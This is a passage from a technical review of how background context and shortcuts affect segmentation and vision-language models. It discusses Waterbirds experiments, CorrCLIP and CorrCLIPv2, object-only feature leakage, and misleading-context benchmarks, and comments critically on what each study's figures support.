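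$$\text{wrong identity} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq \text{background}\big]$$

Missed pixels are those the network labels "background", and the rest are correct. The table gives results for a convolutional encoder (ResNet-50) and a transformer (MiT-B2), both trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss.

| Dataset and encoder | Training correlation | Correct | Wrong identity | Missed |
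|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 50% | 91.6% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 95% | 83.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Birds, MiT-B2 | 50% | 91.5% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Birds, MiT-B2 | 95% | 87.1% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 50% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 95% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| Cats and dogs, MiT-B2 | 50% | 90.1% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Cats and dogs, MiT-B2 | 95% | 88.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

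With ResNet-50 on the bird images, the stronger correlation added 8.3 points of error, 6.9 of them from wrong identities. The network still detected nearly all of the bird but misidentified more of it. These averages include birds on their usual backgrounds. If the wrong-identity share there stayed at 5.7%, it would have to be about 19.5% on unusual backgrounds to average 12.6%.

Changing the training method didn't prevent this. Achara and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards overlap, a method that gives more weight to groups with high error, and an augmentation that alters only the background. Across all eight combinations of encoder and method, wrong identities on the bird images rose by 3.9 to 7.0 points, while missed pixels rose by at most 1.4 points.

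The effect on cats and dogs was smaller and less consistent. Wrong identities rose in six of the eight combinations and fell in the other two, including a drop from 14.9% to 11.1% with ResNet-50 and altered backgrounds. The paper describes the increase as consistent on both datasets, but these figures support that only for the birds. Cats and dogs may be easier to tell apart than the two kinds of bird, which would make the background less useful to the network.

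### Confusion that remains without the background

A network might misname a bird because it uses the background at test time, or because it never learned enough about birds. To investigate this, Achara and colleagues replaced all background pixels with a uniform average colour. Networks trained with the 95% correlation still assigned somewhat more wrong identities than those trained on balanced data, especially on the bird images.

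The network may have learned less about what distinguishes the birds because the backgrounds in its training data correlated with the labels. Alternatively, a network that relies heavily on backgrounds may perform poorly when the background is blank. In either case, removing the background at test time did not fully undo the effect of the training data. OCCAM's success with isolated birds is consistent with this, because CLIP had not trained on the Waterbirds correlation.

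In the reverse test, the researchers hid the animal under a uniform patch and kept the background. This caused the largest increase in wrong identifications. On the bird images, the networks still located the hidden bird with an overlap of about 0.80 or more. The paper concludes that the background alone can reveal where the bird is, but the patch has the bird's outline, which could also reveal its location.

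The researchers also tested directly for context leakage. They averaged ResNet-50's features over the pixels of each animal and trained a simple classifier to predict the setting from the average. The test groups were balanced, so knowing the kind of animal didn't help predict the setting. When ResNet-50 had been trained with the 95% correlation, a few components of the animal's features were enough to predict the setting. This shows that the features contain information about the background, but not that the network uses it to name the animal.

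Wrong identities were at least partly predictable. For each pixel that a network labelled as an animal, Achara and colleagues measured how evenly the network split its probability between the two animals. Most wrong identities were in the images where the network was least certain, but with the stronger correlation they also appeared in images where it was more confident.

All of these networks learned from masks, in datasets where the researchers set the correlation, so the 12.6% is not an estimate of the error rate of a zero-shot model such as CLIP.

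### When a shortcut hides the object

In the bird images, the background predicts the kind of bird but not its position, so a shortcut should affect the predicted kind more than the outline. Other shortcuts make the outline less accurate. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline anatomical structures in pregnancy ultrasound images. Clinicians had added text and measurement marks to these images, and particular marks usually appeared with particular structures.

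When the researchers erased the marks from the test images, the network's Dice score (twice the overlap divided by the combined area of the predicted and true regions) fell from 77.0% to 70.9% for the head and from 76.3% to 71.8% for the cervix. They also compared the network's outlines on frozen video frames before and after a clinician added marks. For the cervix, the Dice score between the two outlines was 82.4% with the original network and 97.0% after training on images without marks.

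Lin and colleagues found a different shortcut in images of skin lesions. Photographers usually place the lesion near the centre, and convolutional networks often add a border of zeros around an image, which makes pixels near the edge recognisable. The network learned to label those pixels as background, so it missed lesions near the edge. Training on randomly cropped images solved the problem. A border of zeros can give a convolutional network some information about location, although Geirhos and colleagues had noted that such a network could not use the location shortcut in their star-and-moon example.

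### Restricting attention between CLIP's patches

In zero-shot segmentation, one model can supply the outlines and another the names. Zhang, Liu and Tang (2024), in *CorrCLIP*, take regions from the segmentation model SAM and let each patch in CLIP's last layer attend only to patches in its own region. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of patches $i$ and $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 when they share a region and 0 otherwise, the attention weight is

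$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{E_{ij}\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k E_{ik}\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is again a temperature. (Patches outside every region follow a looser rule.) This restriction alone raised mIoU from 53.6% to 68.1% on VOC with a background class, and from 19.3% to 24.0% on ADE20K.

To find out which connections between patches harm segmentation, the researchers first let each patch attend only to patches of its own class, then gradually added patches from other classes. Segmentation got steadily worse, even when they added only the most similar patches. The choice of region mattered much more than the weights within it. Equal weights for every patch in a region scored 73.4% on VOC, compared with 74.2% for weights based on DINO's features.

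These gains don't show that restricting attention prevents shortcuts, because mIoU on these benchmarks counts only segmentation errors. When a bird patch absorbs information from the water, it may move towards the word "water", which is a segmentation error even if the bird is a waterbird. In Waterbirds classification, the harmful shift is towards "waterbird". Restricting attention could reduce both shifts.

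### Averaging over many images of an object

In CorrCLIPv2, Zhang and colleagues average an object's features with those of similar objects in other images to try to cancel the effect of mixing in CLIP's earlier layers. If the objects appear in varied surroundings, the feature shifts caused by context should partly cancel out, as in anchor pre-training.

The first experiment tested the idea with an oracle, a version of the method that is given each object's true class. It groups all objects in a dataset by class and averages each object's features with those of randomly chosen objects from the same class. Its mIoU was 31.2 points higher than CorrCLIP's on the 59-class version of PASCAL Context and 27.7 points higher on COCO's 80 object classes.

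The researchers interpret these gains as evidence that context causes objects' features to drift, but the oracle would also correct errors with other causes. Suppose a cat in a dark cage has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat" and 0.24 to "fence", while 19 other cats average 0.28 and 0.18. Averaging all 20 gives about 0.28 and 0.18, so the label changes from "fence" to "cat". The same would happen if blur, bad lighting or an odd angle had caused the error. Even a rock wrongly annotated as a cat would probably get the label "cat", because the method uses the annotation to choose the other 19 objects.

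The practical version works without the true classes. It stores features for 2.9 million regions from 118,000 unlabelled images, finds the 20 regions that look most similar to the object, and combines their average with the original prediction. For the smaller CLIP model, this raised mIoU on PASCAL Context from 50.8% to 55.5%, and the average over ten benchmarks from 44.2% to 47.7%. The oracle version's much larger gains therefore depend heavily on knowing the class.

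Two further tests show how much errors in naming regions limit the results. Replacing generated masks with true ones raised CorrCLIPv2's mIoU on ADE20K from 33.2% to 46.1%, but many errors remained even with the correct outlines. In a separate test with a larger CLIP model, limiting the candidate names to classes present in each image raised mIoU from 36.5% to 58.1%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting which classes are in an image before segmenting it. This could bring the shortcut back if the prediction relied on the scene. For a photograph of a landbird at a lake, it might leave out "landbird", and the model would then be unable to name the bird correctly, however well it had separated the bird from the water.

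### How much an object's features depend on its surroundings

Meivar and Avidan (2026) test leakage in vision-language encoders more directly in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*. They took about 3,200 objects from COCO photographs and averaged each encoder's features within the object's exact outline. For each object, they then searched about 845,000 objects for the closest match from another image and checked whether it belonged to the same category. To measure the effect of context, they repeated the search with everything outside the object painted grey, keeping the object's pixels and the averaged locations the same.

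| Encoder | Whole photograph | Object only | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (512 pixels) | 85.8% | 47.1% | 55% |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 76.7% | 37.0% | 48% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 88.2% | 59.3% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on labels | 68.2% | 45.0% | 66% |

ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network, so self-attention is not the only cause of leakage. The features at one location in a deep convolutional network also depend on a large part of the image.

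The drop reflects both the loss of useful context and the encoder mixing the grey into the object's features. In most failed searches, the object's features had moved closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own category. The searched images also kept their natural backgrounds, which put the grey ones at a disadvantage. But pixels outside the outline must affect the features inside it, because only those pixels changed.

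Accuracy fell most on small objects. Averaged over ten encoders, it fell to 20% of its original value on the smallest third of objects and to 80% on the largest third. An exact mask therefore protects least when the background covers most of the image.

Slots didn't solve the problem either. With FT-DINOSAUR, slot vectors and features averaged over masks from the same encoder were equally accurate on isolated objects. The slots kept a larger share of their whole-photograph accuracy (42.5%, compared with 33.0%) only because they were less accurate on whole photographs.

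These findings also matter for CorrCLIPv2, which uses features from another vision encoder to find similar objects. If those features also depend on context, a search for objects similar to a caged cat may return other caged animals, and averaging over them would preserve the cage's influence.

### Segmentation from text in altered scenes

*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing an object's surroundings makes segmentation models accept a name suggested by the new scene. For example, when shown a teddy bear in the snow, a model should mark it when asked for a "teddy bear" but return nothing for "polar bear". The benchmark has 593 such cases and 1,111 in which an object has a misleading surface, such as a suitcase painted with giraffe markings. The table gives the share of wrong names each model accepted.

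| Model | Misleading surroundings | Misleading surface |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| SAM 3 | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| YOLO-World | 70.5% | 18.7% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 98.1% | 90.5% |

Most of the wrongly accepted masks covered the object itself, so the models often located the object but accepted the wrong name for it. Grounded SAM 2 accepted almost every misleading name of either kind, so its result is little help in isolating the effect of context. YOLO-World's much higher rate with misleading surroundings is more suggestive of a context effect, but the two sets use different objects and names. Visual similarity may explain some of the difference, since a skateboarder looks much like a snowboarder even without snow.

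The missing control is a test of the same wrong name on the original photograph. If a model already accepts "polar bear" for a teddy bear in a living room, the snow in the edited version didn't cause the error. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) describes a benchmark of 3,673 pairs of original and edited objects, but it changes the object and keeps the scene.

A model that accepts a wrong name for an object does not necessarily prefer it to the right one. The test prompts the model with each name separately, so it can accept both, whereas in zero-shot classification it must choose between them. When the surroundings were misleading, a model missed the object under its right name but marked it under the wrong one in at most 1.5% of cases.

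SAM 3's low rate is some evidence that its poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came from failing to recognize the birds rather than from relying on the water. Using the chat model GPT-5.5 to check SAM 3's answers reduced errors overall, but raised the acceptance rate for names suggested by the surroundings from 7.9% to 12.0%.

Nearby objects matter as well as scenery. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie et al., 2026) compares models' scores on COCO photographs of objects in usual pairings, such as a skateboard with a person, and unusual ones, such as a skateboard with a cat. Across five model families, scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower on the unusual pairings, and the gap was largest for OpenCLIP. The models included detectors, which must locate each object as well as name it. The two sets of photographs may also differ in other ways, so the pairings may not explain the whole gap.

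### A test for models trained to group

A model can therefore separate an object from its surroundings while the name it gives the object still depends on them. CLIPpy's high mIoU on VOC does not rule this out. The bird images of Achara and colleagues would test it better. CLIPpy and GroupViT could segment them zero-shot, with results reported separately for each combination of bird and background. If grouping keeps the background from affecting the name, the share of pixels with the wrong identity should be low on both land and water, and about the same. Neither model appears to have been tested this way.
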